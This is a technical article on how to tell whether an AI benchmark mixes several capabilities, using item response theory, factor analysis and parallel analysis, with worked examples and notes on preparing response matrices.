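# Benchmarks that mix several capabilities: how to detect the mixture and how to read the scores

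## What a benchmark score assumes, and what it means for a benchmark to mix capabilities

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. The result is usually one number, the percentage of questions a model passed, and people read it as a measure of one ability or tendency, such as reasoning, coding, or refusing harmful requests. That reading is natural if every question draws on the same ability. But many benchmarks contain questions that draw on different abilities, and a model can be strong in one and weak in another. Psychometricians, who measure abilities and traits from people's answers to tests, have worked on this problem for over a century, and researchers now use their methods to audit AI benchmarks.

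### Two models that both score 60

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, 60 of one kind and 40 of another. To make it concrete, let the 60 be arithmetic problems and the 40 be questions of medical fact. Two invented models take it:

| | Arithmetic (60) | Medicine (40) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Model B | 30 | 30 | 60 |

A passes 83% of the arithmetic and a quarter of the medicine, while B passes half of the arithmetic and three quarters of the medicine. B is much better for medical questions, but the overall scores give no reason to prefer either model.

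The tie also depends on the mix of questions. A leads by 33 percentage points on arithmetic and B by 50 points on medicine, and at 60 to 40 the two leads happen to cancel. If the proportions were swapped and the pass rates stayed the same, A would get about 48 and B 65. So a ranking on a mixed benchmark depends partly on how many questions of each kind the designers include, and they often have no deep rationale for that number. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a chapter of the 2026 textbook *AI Measurement Science* by Truong and Koyejo, AI benchmarks frequently start from convenience samples of existing data.

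Real models show the same pattern. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 language models on 44 tasks. It singles out two models with nearly equal ratings (1322 and 1316) on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between pairs of answers, but quite different profiles across the underlying skills.

A mixed score can still be useful. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) discusses safety suites, which add up results on bias, toxicity, jailbreaks and refusal. It grants that the total can rank models on overall safety, and that an overall ranking is enough for some purposes. But the total cannot support a claim that one model is safer than another in a particular respect, and safety decisions often depend on such claims.

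### The table behind the score

In testing, an item is a question or task that gets its own mark. An evaluation produces a response matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per item, in which each cell records a pass (1) or a fail (0). Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, another chapter of the same textbook, lists the sizes of many response matrices. The one for MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions across 14 domains, has 48 models and 12,257 items. The one for SWE-bench Verified, whose items are real issues in software projects, has 134 rows and 500 items. Each of its rows is a model together with the surrounding program that lets it search files and run code.

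A benchmark score is the average of one row, so it shows how many items the model passed but not which ones. A and B differ only in which items they passed.

People rarely care about those particular items, though. They want to know about a construct, the attribute they take the score to measure, such as reasoning or refusal of harmful requests. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so going from "passed 430 of 500 questions" to "has strong reasoning ability" is an inference. Stanford AIMS Lab distinguishes it from the more familiar inference from these 500 questions to another 500 of the same sort. Adding questions makes the estimate for the next 500 more precise but doesn't strengthen the inference to the construct.

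A latent dimension is an axis along which models differ, which an analyst estimates from the response matrix. This statistical result may or may not correspond to the construct, which is an idea that people bring to the benchmark. Given the answers of enough models, an analyst could probably recover two axes from the invented benchmark without seeing the labels "arithmetic" and "medicine", but the matrix would not contain names for them.

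Charles Spearman introduced factor analysis, a method for finding such axes, in 1904 to separate what a group of tests have in common from what is peculiar to each. Louis Thurstone extended it to several factors in the 1930s. Educational testers later developed item response theory (IRT), a family of models that *Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes as latent factor models tailored to people's answers to test items. When these methods are applied to AI, the test-takers are AI models. Maimon and colleagues stress that the analogy is mathematical and implies nothing about how the models think.

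Testing models instead of people does affect the statistics. A school test may have thousands of pupils and a few dozen items. Stewart and colleagues had 81 models and 398 items, and models from one developer are not independent examinees because they share training pipelines. Models are easier to test in one respect. A pupil who sees the same question fifty times will remember it, but a model with no memory between queries can answer it afresh each time, so researchers can estimate its chance of passing directly. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* emphasizes this advantage because in human testing that chance can only be inferred from a single answer.

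### Three assumptions behind an average

Reading a row average as an amount of ability takes three things for granted.

One assumption is that, apart from noise, a single number per model accounts for which items it passes. Psychometricians call a test that meets this assumption unidimensional. The benchmark that A and B took does not meet it.

Another is local independence. Once an analyst knows a model's ability, learning that the model passed one item should carry no further information about whether it passes the next. In symbols, the probability of a whole row of answers Y₁, …, Y_M is the product of the separate probabilities:

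P(Y₁, …, Y_M | θ) = P(Y₁ | θ) × … × P(Y_M | θ)

where θ is the ability. Items that share a reading passage or a prompt template can break this. If ten items concern one passage and a model misreads it, the model will probably fail all ten, and the average counts one mistake ten times. A hidden second ability produces much the same symptom. Among models with a total of 60, those that pass one medical question are more likely to pass another, because they are the ones like B. So leftover correlation between items can point to a second dimension, but an analyst has to rule out the duller explanation of shared text first.

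The remaining assumption is that the score stands for the construct. A benchmark can satisfy the other two and fail here. Stanford AIMS Lab imagines a coding benchmark whose items come from a popular tutorial site, where the top models turn out to be the ones that trained on the site. The rankings are stable and the internal checks come back clean, but the ability in question is memory for particular solutions. (On the strictest view, a test is valid only if differences in the construct cause the differences in scores.)

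Educational testers have to argue for these assumptions. In *Position: Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite the American *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which call for evidence about a test's internal structure, meaning whether its items measure one thing, before anyone treats a single total as a meaningful summary. Averages alone can't provide this evidence, so Jiang and colleagues want benchmark developers to release results for each item.

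### The formulas

The two-parameter model of item response theory gives the chance that a model passes an item:

P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability. Its zero point and unit are conventions, often set so that abilities have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model has an even chance of passing. The item's discrimination, a, determines how steeply that chance rises with ability. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. For an item with a = 1.5 and b = 0, a model of average ability (θ = 0) passes with probability σ(0) = 0.5, and a model one unit above average (θ = 1) passes with probability σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82.

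The formula also shows when a plain count of passes loses no information about ability. Suppose Y_j is 1 for a pass on item j and 0 for a fail. In the logarithm of the probability of a row of answers, the only term that links ability to the particular answers is θ × Σ a_j Y_j. In the Rasch model, every item has the same discrimination, so this sum is a multiple of the number of passes, and two models with equal counts get equal ability estimates whichever items they passed. If discriminations differ, the right summary is a count weighted by discrimination, so passing only an item with a = 2 is stronger evidence of ability than passing only one with a = 0.5. Stanford AIMS Lab concludes that evaluators should test whether the Rasch model fits before they trust an average. Very few leaderboards can have passed this test. Unequal discriminations are a milder problem than mixing, because better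 weights correct for them, whereas no set of weights makes one number describe both A and B.

Multidimensional item response theory (MIRT) gives each model several abilities:

P(pass) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … − d), or σ(Σ a_k θ_k − d) for short

The symbol θ_k is the model's ability on dimension k, and a_k states how strongly the item draws on that ability. The single number d is the item's overall demand, so a larger d means a harder item. With one dimension, d equals a × b and the formula reduces to the earlier one. (Some texts add the last term instead of subtracting it, among them Briggs, in *An Introduction to Multidimensional IRT with mirt*, and there a larger d means an easier item.)

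The a_k are the item's loadings, in the sense used by *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), which applies the formula to language models. Factor analysts usually put loadings on a correlation scale, λ, which for a single dimension converts to a = λ/√(1 − λ²). In an example from Ackerman, Gierl and Walker's *Using Multidimensional Item Response Theory to Evaluate Educational and Psychological Tests* (2003), a correlation of 0.6 becomes a discrimination of 0.75. This conversion is for an older version of the model based on the normal curve. Multiplying by about 1.7 gives the value for the formula here, roughly 1.3.

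Now take a model with abilities (1, −1), one unit above average on the first dimension and one below on the second. An item that draws only on the first ability, with a₁ = 1.5 and d = 0, gives it a chance of σ(1.5) = 0.82. An item that draws only on the second, with a₂ = 1.5 and d = 0, gives σ(−1.5) = 0.18. The table adds two more models and an item that draws equally on both abilities:

| Abilities | Item on ability 1 | Item on ability 2 | Item on both |
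|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| (−1, 1) | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three models have an expected score of 50% on a benchmark with equal numbers of the two single-ability items. They also score 50% on a benchmark made up entirely of the third kind of item, but in that case no split of the questions would distinguish them.

### Mixing between items and mixing within them

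Those two benchmarks mix capabilities in two different ways. *A Multidimensional Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Ability* (2018) credits the standard names for these to Adams, Wilson and Wang, who proposed them in 1997. In a between-item multidimensional test, each item measures one dimension, but different items measure different ones. In a within-item multidimensional test, a single item may measure more than one.

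Between-item mixing is the easier case to interpret. Ackerman and colleagues give the example of a mathematics test in which some items are algebra and the rest geometry. Briggs notes that such a test is in effect several one-dimensional tests taken by the same people. HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, seems to be an AI example. The version Stewart and colleagues analysed has 199 direct harmful requests, 99 requests placed inside a longer scenario, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. They argue that whether a model reproduces a song lyric depends mostly on whether it memorised the lyric in training, whereas whether it helps with a phishing email depends on its disposition to refuse. An evaluator who suspects this kind of mixing can at least score the groups separately.

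Capabilities are harder to separate when a single item mixes them. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) describes a question from BBQ, a test of social stereotyping, about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber. The model has to avoid assumptions about age and keep track of who is who, so a wrong answer could come from failing at either.

A school test analysed by Ackerman and colleagues shows how faint the evidence of a mixture can be. The test had 35 mathematics items, answered by 6,000 ninth-graders in Alberta. Two experienced reviewers judged that every item needed general mathematical ability and that six also needed spatial ability. For one of those six, the fitted model gave a discrimination of 0.55 on mathematics and 0.30 on spatial ability, so the item measured both, but mainly mathematics. A significance test separated the six items from the other 29 (p = 0.004). But even with 6,000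 test-takers, far more than the number of models in most AI audits, a clustering procedure never put all six in a group of their own, and a general index showed only weak multidimensionality.

When one item needs two abilities, the formula above adds them together. Psychometricians call it compensatory because strength in one ability can make up for weakness in the other. In 1978 Sympson proposed an alternative that multiplies two separate chances of success, one for each ability. The model with abilities (1, −1) then passes the mixed item with probability 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.15, while the balanced model (0, 0) passes with probability 0.25. The multiplying version seems more accurate for the BBQ question, since a model that has lost track of who is who gains little from being free of prejudice. Analysts mostly use the compensatory version anyway. It is the default in Briggs's software, and Stewart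 and colleagues' model has the same additive form.

### Harder questions, and questions on other topics

Two groups of items can have very different pass rates and still measure the same ability. Suppose models C and D take the invented benchmark. C passes 48 of the arithmetic problems and 20 of the medical questions, and D passes 30 and 8. Both do worse on medicine, but C is ahead on both parts. A single ability accounts for all four numbers exactly if every discrimination is 1, C is 1.39 units above D, and the medical questions are 1.39 units harder than the arithmetic problems.

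A and B do not fit any such account. In the two-parameter model, the difference between two models' log-odds of passing an item is a(θ_A − θ_B). The discrimination a is normally positive, so the difference has the same sign on every item, and the better model should be ahead on both easy and hard questions. But A is ahead by 20 on arithmetic and behind by 20 on medicine. If the items are independent, luck would typically shift either gap by four or five questions, so it does not explain the reversal.

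Cruder methods can confuse the two situations. Ackerman and colleagues warn that factor analysis of pass/fail data may return factors that merely group items of similar difficulty. Suppose 90% of models pass one item, 10% pass another, and every model that passes the hard item also passes the easy one, as a single ability would predict. The ordinary correlation between the items is still only 0.11, while two equally hard items in perfect agreement would correlate at 1. An analyst who sees easy items correlating with easy ones and hard with hard may conclude that there are two abilities when there is only one. This is a major reason to use IRT, which first estimates each item's difficulty and discrimination and then looks for structure in what remains.

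Topic labels are also a poor guide, because they describe what the questions are about, and differences between models need not follow subject boundaries. Jiang and colleagues ran a factor analysis on the answers of 72 models to 1,000 MMLU-Pro items and kept four factors, which did not match the subjects. One factor grouped formal, multi-step quantitative problems and another grouped recall of specialist facts, and two items in the same subject, such as psychology, could have very different loadings. The factor names are tentative, because GPT-5 proposed them from the highest-loading items and the researchers then revised them, but the mismatch between factors and subjects does not depend on the names.

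Their other example is a BabiQA task in which models deduce, from a few sentences, which animal a character is afraid of. The task should measure basic deduction, but its 1,000 items fell into three clusters, distinguished by the correct answer (sheep, mouse, cat or wolf). Models apparently differed partly in which animal they tended to name.

A benchmark can also cover many topics and need only one dimension. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) hypothesizes that language models' performance is closer to one-dimensional than people's, because the models share a training objective, predicting internet text, that may dominate their performance on all tasks. The paper tests this on questions from five subject areas of MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. The hypothesis is plausible for tests of knowledge. It is less plausible for refusals, which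 developers shape deliberately in later training, and Stewart and colleagues found that HarmBench needs more than one dimension.

Fitting a one-ability model does not show which case applies. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) points out that an analysis with a single θ per model cannot detect whether that θ combines separate constructs. For example, the Rasch model gives A and B exactly the same ability on the invented benchmark and treats both 20-question gaps as noise.

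## Preparing the data: questions, models and scoring

Detecting a mixture of capabilities requires a response matrix. To build one, the analyst decides whether to keep single questions or category averages, which models to include and how many, and what counts as a pass. A careless choice can produce a dimension unrelated to capability, or hide one that reflects a capability.

### Single questions or category averages

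Many evaluators publish only an average for each category of a benchmark, but analysing these averages can give a different result from analysing individual questions. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) compared the two using principal components on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests whether models can call software functions correctly. The first component is the weighted combination of columns along which models differ most, and the second accounts for as much as possible of the remaining differences. The second component had 26% of the variance when the table had one column per category, but only 5% when it had one column per question, where the first component had 81%. An analyst with the category table might report two abilities, even though the question-level table looks close to one-dimensional.

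Sha and Zhao argue that only item-level analysis cleanly separates differences in capability from differences in task difficulty. Weighting probably matters too, because a table of averages gives each category one column regardless of how many questions it has, so a small, unusual category counts as much as a large, ordinary one.

Averaging scores within categories can also hide a dimension. Suppose the designers of the invented benchmark sort its 100 questions into ten categories by setting (a hospital, a shop, a school and so on), each with six arithmetic problems and four medical questions. In every category, model A correctly answers five arithmetic problems and one medical question, and model B correctly answers three of each. Both models score 6 out of 10 each time, so their rows in the category table are identical.

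Something similar may happen in MMLU-Pro. Sha and Zhao summarise how variation is spread using effective dimensionality, which is 1 when all the variation lies on one axis. It is 1.1 when calculated from the 14 subject averages and 6.8 when calculated from individual questions. Pass/fail data inflate the second figure, but Sha and Zhao's corrected estimate is still about 4. This fits Jiang, Zhang and colleagues' finding that MMLU-Pro's factors cut across its subjects.

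Item-level analysis needs data that evaluators often discard once they have the average. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a newer version of the position paper by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, argues that publishing item-level data in a standard format should be the default. One of its examples is that newer models score markedly higher on MMLU-Pro than older ones did on MMLU, even though MMLU-Pro was designed to be harder. Readers cannot tell from the averages whether the models improved, the questions became too easy to separate them, or the questions leaked into training data.

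One objection to publishing test questions is that it makes such leaks more likely. The paper replies that open data let more people detect contamination, which is true, but detection does not undo a leak. A developer who wants to keep the questions private could still release a table of passes and fails, with the questions identified only by number. An analyst can count dimensions from that table and needs the text of the questions only to interpret them.

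Public collections are growing. OpenEval, which accompanies the position paper, has more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items from 444 models, although some of its datasets cover only 11 models. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a repository that covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, but contributors do not have to include item-level files.

Results pooled from different sources may not be comparable. Batzner and colleagues cite reported MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the same model, LLaMA 65B, a gap that came from different evaluation software. If half the rows of a matrix come from one program and half from another, the analysis may find a dimension that separates the programs. Models that appear in both sources help link them. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) combines item-level MMLU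 results from two leaderboards, 6,544 model entries in all, and gives each model that appears on both a single ability.

### Which models count as separate test-takers

Large model pools usually come from public leaderboards, where many models are closely related. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Many were fine-tunes (base models trained further), merges (several models combined into one) or quantizations (models stored at lower numerical precision) of a few base models. Hardy and colleagues call this pseudo-replication and warn that it makes estimates look more precise than they are and biases the estimated structure towards the dominant model families.

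If one model in a pool of 40 passes a set of questions and all the others fail them, the column of scores for each question has a variance of 1/40 × 39/40 = 0.024. If nine of the other models are near-copies of that model and also pass, the variance is 10/40 × 30/40 = 0.19, almost eight times as much. The scores on these questions are also correlated, so the questions can easily produce a dimension of their own. That dimension would reflect a base model that many people happened to fine-tune.

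The MMLU audit mentioned earlier, *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, used 1,000 leaderboard models, which reduce to 869 distinct checkpoints (saved versions of a model) and only 50 combinations of base family and size. The paper treats this redundancy as harmless for estimating item difficulty but not for statistics that count models, so it also reports model-level statistics for the deduplicated pool. Item difficulties from two random halves of 500 models each correlated at 0.99, but the halves contain mostly the same families, so the correlation is weak evidence about the difficulties a pool with other families would give.

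In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for wrong answer keys in seven benchmarks with 20,986 items in total. To avoid including closely related models together, they correlated every pair of models' rows of correct and incorrect answers before fitting anything, and selected models so that no pair reached 0.8. The resulting pool had 114 models, from an open model with 0.8 billion parameters to frontier systems, and its highest correlation was 0.78.

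This filter is simple and doesn't require knowing how the models were trained, which developers often keep secret. But it is rough, because unrelated models of equal ability can also have similar rows. Suppose two models each pass the easy half of a benchmark's items with probability 0.95 and the hard half with probability 0.05. Even if they err independently on each item, their rows will correlate at 0.81, and the filter will classify them as related. An analyst can avoid this by subtracting each item's expected pass rate, given the model's ability, before correlating the rows.

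The similarity between related models also depends on the questions. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) examined a family of Qwen2.5 fine-tunes whose answers correlated at 0.94 on MMLU but only 0.40 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The correlation over all items was 0.90, close to the MMLU figure because MMLU has more than ten times as many questions. A filter at 0.8 would remove these models from an MMLU analysis but keep them for GSM8K, so it makes sense to run the filter separately for each benchmark.

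### How many models

AI audits usually have far more questions than models, and the extra questions do not make up for having too few models. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) reports simulations in which adding questions improved the estimates of models' abilities but did little for the estimates of item properties, which improved when there were more models. The search for dimensions depends heavily on item properties because they include the loadings.

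Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how far the usual software copes. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and simulated response matrices under three common IRT models. Since they had generated the data themselves, they knew the true values. Over 18,000 conditions they compared four estimation tools:

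- Marginal maximum likelihood averages over an assumed distribution of abilities, usually a bell curve, and picks the item parameters that make the data most probable.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws a large number of plausible parameter sets, and their spread shows the uncertainty.
- Variational inference replaces this sampling with a faster approximation.
- A neural "pseudo-Siamese" estimator trains a network with separate branches for models and items. It comes from Zhou, Huang and colleagues, in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, who fitted it to 12 models.

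The classical estimators sometimes became infeasible on large benchmarks. The scalable ones could give unreliable rankings and item properties when the model set was small or its abilities did not follow a bell curve. Both problems can arise in AI evaluations, which often combine a large benchmark with a small, lopsided set of models, such as clusters of old small models and new large ones.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimates item difficulties from just 12 models, then removes one model at a time and refits. On every benchmark, the new difficulties correlated with the original ones at 0.97 or more on average. But each refit uses 11 of the original 12 models, so the test shows only that no single model dominates the estimates. A different set of 12 models might give different results. The test also covers only difficulty, and discrimination is much harder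 to estimate.

An example shows the problem with estimating discrimination. If four models have abilities of −1, −0.3, 0.3 and 1, the two stronger ones might pass an item that the two weaker ones fail. With the difficulty b set at 0, the joint probability of these four answers under the two-parameter model is 0.18 if the discrimination a is 1, 0.66 if a is 5, and 0.995 if a is 20. The probability keeps rising towards 1 as a grows, so no finite value fits best, and the estimate depends on the limits built into the software.

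With hundreds of models, at least one would probably break the perfect order and make the estimate finite. With few models, perfect or near-perfect splits are common. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) used 29 models to study Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Between 14% and 26% of the items had an estimated discrimination above 5, which is a loading of about 0.95 or more by the conversion given earlier. A few items with such loadings can pull a dimension towards themselves, even if all they have in common is that they happened to split the models almost perfectly.

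The usual remedy is a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is before the analysis. The software then finds the value that best fits the data and the prior together, so it chooses an extreme discrimination only if the improvement in fit outweighs that value's implausibility. With a log-normal prior for a (median 1, standard deviation 0.5 on the log scale), the best estimate in the four-model example is about 0.9. This is close to the prior because four answers are very little evidence. With a thousand models, the data would influence the estimate far more than the prior.

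Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, measured how much this helps on benchmarks of harmful requests. They split their models at random into two halves and fitted the two-parameter model to each. Then they took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and checked how much of it remained in the second:

| | Without priors | With priors |
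|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Without priors, then, most of the apparent sharpness of the "best" items was luck. Priors narrow the gap between the two halves partly by pulling both sets of estimates towards the same centre, which would happen even if they did nothing to identify better items. The improvement is still useful because extreme estimates distort later steps, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that most estimates did not change.

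Other analysts limited the discriminations instead. Land and Bikel kept each one between 1/15 and 15 during the fit, and Sharma and colleagues capped theirs at 5 after the fit. Capping afterwards is the weakest of these remedies, because the extreme values have already influenced the estimates of the models' abilities.

### From answers to passes and fails

Multiple-choice answers can be checked against a key, but for many other tasks a person or a program has to judge the answer. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues sorted eight safety benchmarks into three factors, scoring each benchmark with the judge its designers prescribed. The four benchmarks judged by a language model fall on one factor, the two that use string matching (a search for set phrases) on another, and the remaining two, which use a classifier and a text-similarity measure, on the third. AdvBench consists of harmful requests, as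 HarmBench does, but it shares a factor with a health benchmark that also uses string matching. This suggests that the judges may have influenced the grouping, although the benchmarks' content may still explain it. Rescoring AdvBench with HarmBench's judge and repeating the analysis would help to show which explanation is right.

Judges also differ in how much noise they add. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reran the same models, the typical model's result changed on 2.8% of items under the classifier and on 25% under the similarity measure. For an item with a pass rate of one half, these figures imply correlations of about 0.94 and 0.5 between a run and its repeat. The two judges scored different benchmarks, so the judge may not be the whole cause. A benchmark scored with the similarity measure will correlate weakly with other benchmarks and with its own repeat runs, and an analyst may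 mistake this for a separate ability. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, apply IRT to the judges themselves and check, among other things, whether they behave consistently when the wording of the prompt varies.

When tasks give partial credit, the analyst can choose a pass mark to convert scores into passes and fails. A model whose code passes eight of ten tests on every task would pass every task with a mark of 50% and fail every task with a mark of 100%. The stricter mark may also test another ability, such as care with unusual inputs. Sha and Zhao used a mark of 0.5 for the seven of their 22 benchmarks that had continuous scores, and found that other marks changed the effective dimensionality by a factor of up to 2.5. The broad grouping of benchmarks into low, medium and high dimensionality held up, so it is safer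 to rely on than the numbers themselves. Another option is to avoid using a pass mark. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* uses the probability a model gives to the correct option where a leaderboard recorded it, and passes and fails elsewhere.

Scoring direction also matters, especially in safety. Refusing counts as good on HarmBench and on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, but as bad on OR-Bench-Hard, whose requests only look harmful. Models' abilities on the first two correlate at 0.89, but each correlates negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, so the average of the three correlations is −0.18. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard, so that refusing raised the score on all three benchmarks, the average was +0.78.

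Reversing a column in an ordinary factor analysis changes only the sign of that column's loadings, not the number of dimensions. But it matters a lot for averages and for IRT software that requires every discrimination to be positive. Such software cannot represent reversed items on the same dimension as the others, so it has to treat them as noise or put them on a separate dimension. *Every Eval Ever* makes the direction explicit with a field for whether a lower score is better.

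Analysts remove items that every model passes or every model fails, because these have no variance and cannot correlate with anything. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* notes that items with almost constant answers, or pairs of items with nearly identical patterns, can also make the fit fail. Removing items can hide a whole topic. Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 items (8%) on which all their generative models gave the same answer, and a large share of these came from safety subsets, where the models agreed on clear cases. An ability that all current models have will not show up in the matrix, but it may appear when someone adds a model that lacks it.

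Land and Bikel looked separately at the items that every model got wrong, because the answer key may be wrong. Items that only some models get wrong can also have a bad key. Stronger models then tend to fail the item more often than weaker ones, and a batch of such items can look like an ability that strong models lack. Their method flags items with this reversed pattern. A strong language model compared several models' opinions on the 200 most suspicious items and judged the key wrong for 95% of them.

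### Missing answers

Gaps in the matrix distort the results most when they depend on the topic. If one developer's safety filter blocks questions about viruses, and the analyst records each blocked question as a fail, that developer's models will appear weak in biology and normal elsewhere. The analysis may then find a biology dimension that reflects the filter rather than the models' ability. Sharma and colleagues found gaps caused by filters, failed requests and rate limits in their data, and kept only the 29 of 36 models with answers to at least 95% of the items.

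Dropping models with gaps avoids false fails but changes the pool. In the safety study, judges failed to score at least one item for 35 of the 169 models, which left 134 for the analysis of dimensions. If the dropped models have something in common, such as unusually long answers, the analysis may miss the dimension on which they differ from the rest. Sharma and colleagues repeated some of their analyses with all 36 models by filling each gap with the item's average pass rate. This keeps the models but tends to weaken correlations. IRT software can instead use only the observed answers, which works well if the gaps are accidental but can mislead if the filter blocks mostly the questions that a model would have failed.

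On a safety benchmark, how to score a blocked request depends on what is being measured. If a request for a weapon recipe is blocked, that is a safe outcome for the product as a whole, but it should be treated as a missing answer when measuring what the model itself would have done.

### Checklist

- Use one column per question, and record the evaluation software, prompt and settings behind each row.
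- Look for near-copies among the models, separately for each benchmark. Repeat the analysis with one model per base family and see whether the dimensions survive.
- Put priors on the discriminations, and compare the estimates from two halves of the model pool.
- Simulate data of the same size from the fitted parameters, and check that the software recovers them.
- Try more than one pass mark, and rescore a sample of answers with a second judge.
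- Write down which direction counts as good for every benchmark.
- List the constant items by topic before removing them, and check the answer keys of items that strong models fail.
- Count missing answers by model and by topic, and do not record them as fails by default.

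## Testing whether one dimension is enough

With a clean response matrix, an analyst can test whether one ability per model accounts for the answers. The simplest tests take a few lines of code, and the most demanding involve fitting several statistical models while hiding some of the answers. Errors in these tests mostly make a benchmark appear to have more dimensions than it does, but some can hide a real dimension.

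### Eigenvalues and random data

The easiest tests start from a table of correlations between items. Each eigenvalue of the table measures how much of the variation among models lies along one axis. Each item contributes 1 to the total, so the eigenvalues for 100 items add up to 100. If all the answers depend on one ability, the first eigenvalue is large and the others are small. But the others are never all equal, because in any finite set of models some unrelated items correlate by chance. The analyst therefore has to know how large an eigenvalue chance alone can produce.

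Horn's parallel analysis, which dates from 1965, finds out by simulation:

1. Compute the eigenvalues of the real data and sort them from largest to smallest.
2. Generate a few hundred random matrices of the same shape and do the same for each.
3. Compare the largest real eigenvalue with the largest random ones, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. Keep dimensions until a real eigenvalue no longer exceeds 95% of its random counterparts.

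Horn's original rule used the average of the random eigenvalues, which is more lenient. In a permutation test, the analyst makes the random matrices by shuffling each column of the real one separately. Every item keeps its pass rate but loses its connection to the other items.

Published studies differ in how many factors they keep. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied parallel analysis to the scores of 156 models on ten popular benchmarks and kept one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) kept five factors for BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

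This test can miss a weaker second dimension when there is a strong general ability. Suppose ten benchmarks form two groups of five, with correlations of 0.8 within a group and 0.65 between groups. Two abilities correlated at about 0.8 would produce this pattern. The eigenvalues are 7.45, 0.95 and eight of 0.2, so the second is well above the rest. But in random data with 156 rows and ten columns, the second eigenvalue is about 1.3, because no single axis accounts for most of the variance. The analyst would therefore keep one factor, with 75% of the variance, and miss the second ability.

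This problem affects the version of parallel analysis that uses principal components. Another version first removes the variance unique to each column. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried both on their eight safety benchmarks. The component version kept two dimensions, though they note that it tends to find too few, and the other version kept three. They treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion. Parallel analysis also performs badly when items depend only weakly on their factors, according to the simulations in *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention*.

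Some analysts skip the random data and divide the first eigenvalue by the second. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* did this for the subjects of MMLU and found a ratio of 12.7 for high school psychology but only 1.7 for abstract algebra. A low ratio may mean that the questions draw on several abilities, or that they barely measure any ability in these models. The algebra results fit the second explanation. Of the 100 questions, 46 had a fitted discrimination of zero, and the typical difficulty of the others was about two standard deviations above the average model's ability. Most models were probably guessing, and random guesses don't produce a dominant dimension.

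### How pass/fail scoring creates dimensions

Ordinary correlations understate how closely pass/fail items are related, because a pass does not record how nearly the model failed. Suppose that each model has a certain aptitude for each item, on a continuous scale, and passes if the aptitude is above a threshold. If the aptitudes for two items correlate at 0.5 and half of the models pass each item, the passes and fails correlate at only 0.33. (At these pass rates, the observed correlation is 2/π times the arcsine of the underlying one.)

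Unequal difficulty is a bigger problem. If the aptitudes for 20 items all correlate at 0.5, a single ability accounts for everything they have in common. Suppose ten of the items are easy, with a pass rate of 90%, and ten are hard, with a pass rate of 10%. Two easy items have an observed correlation of 0.25, as do two hard ones, but an easy item and a hard one correlate at only 0.10. The eigenvalues are 4.25, 2.25 and eighteen of 0.75. With 150 models, random data would rarely have a second eigenvalue above 1.8, so parallel analysis would keep two dimensions. The second is the contrast between easy and hard items that Ackerman and colleagues warn about.

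Shuffling the columns doesn't prevent this error. It preserves each item's pass rate but destroys whatever the items share, and the spurious axis only arises when items of unequal difficulty share a real ability. The random matrices that Stewart and colleagues matched to HarmBench's pass rates have the same limitation. A permutation test can provide good evidence that something connects the items. To test for a second dimension, it is better to compare the real data with data simulated from a fitted one-ability model, in which each item has its own difficulty and discrimination.

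In *Risky Business*, van der Eijk and Rose (2015) simulated 2,400 surveys in which a single dimension drove all the answers, to measure how often factor analysis finds too many dimensions. Each survey had 2,000 respondents and five answer categories. With ten questions, parallel analysis on ordinary correlations found too many factors in 36% of the surveys when respondents' positions followed a bell curve, and in 43% when they were skewed. With five questions, it found too many in at most 3%.

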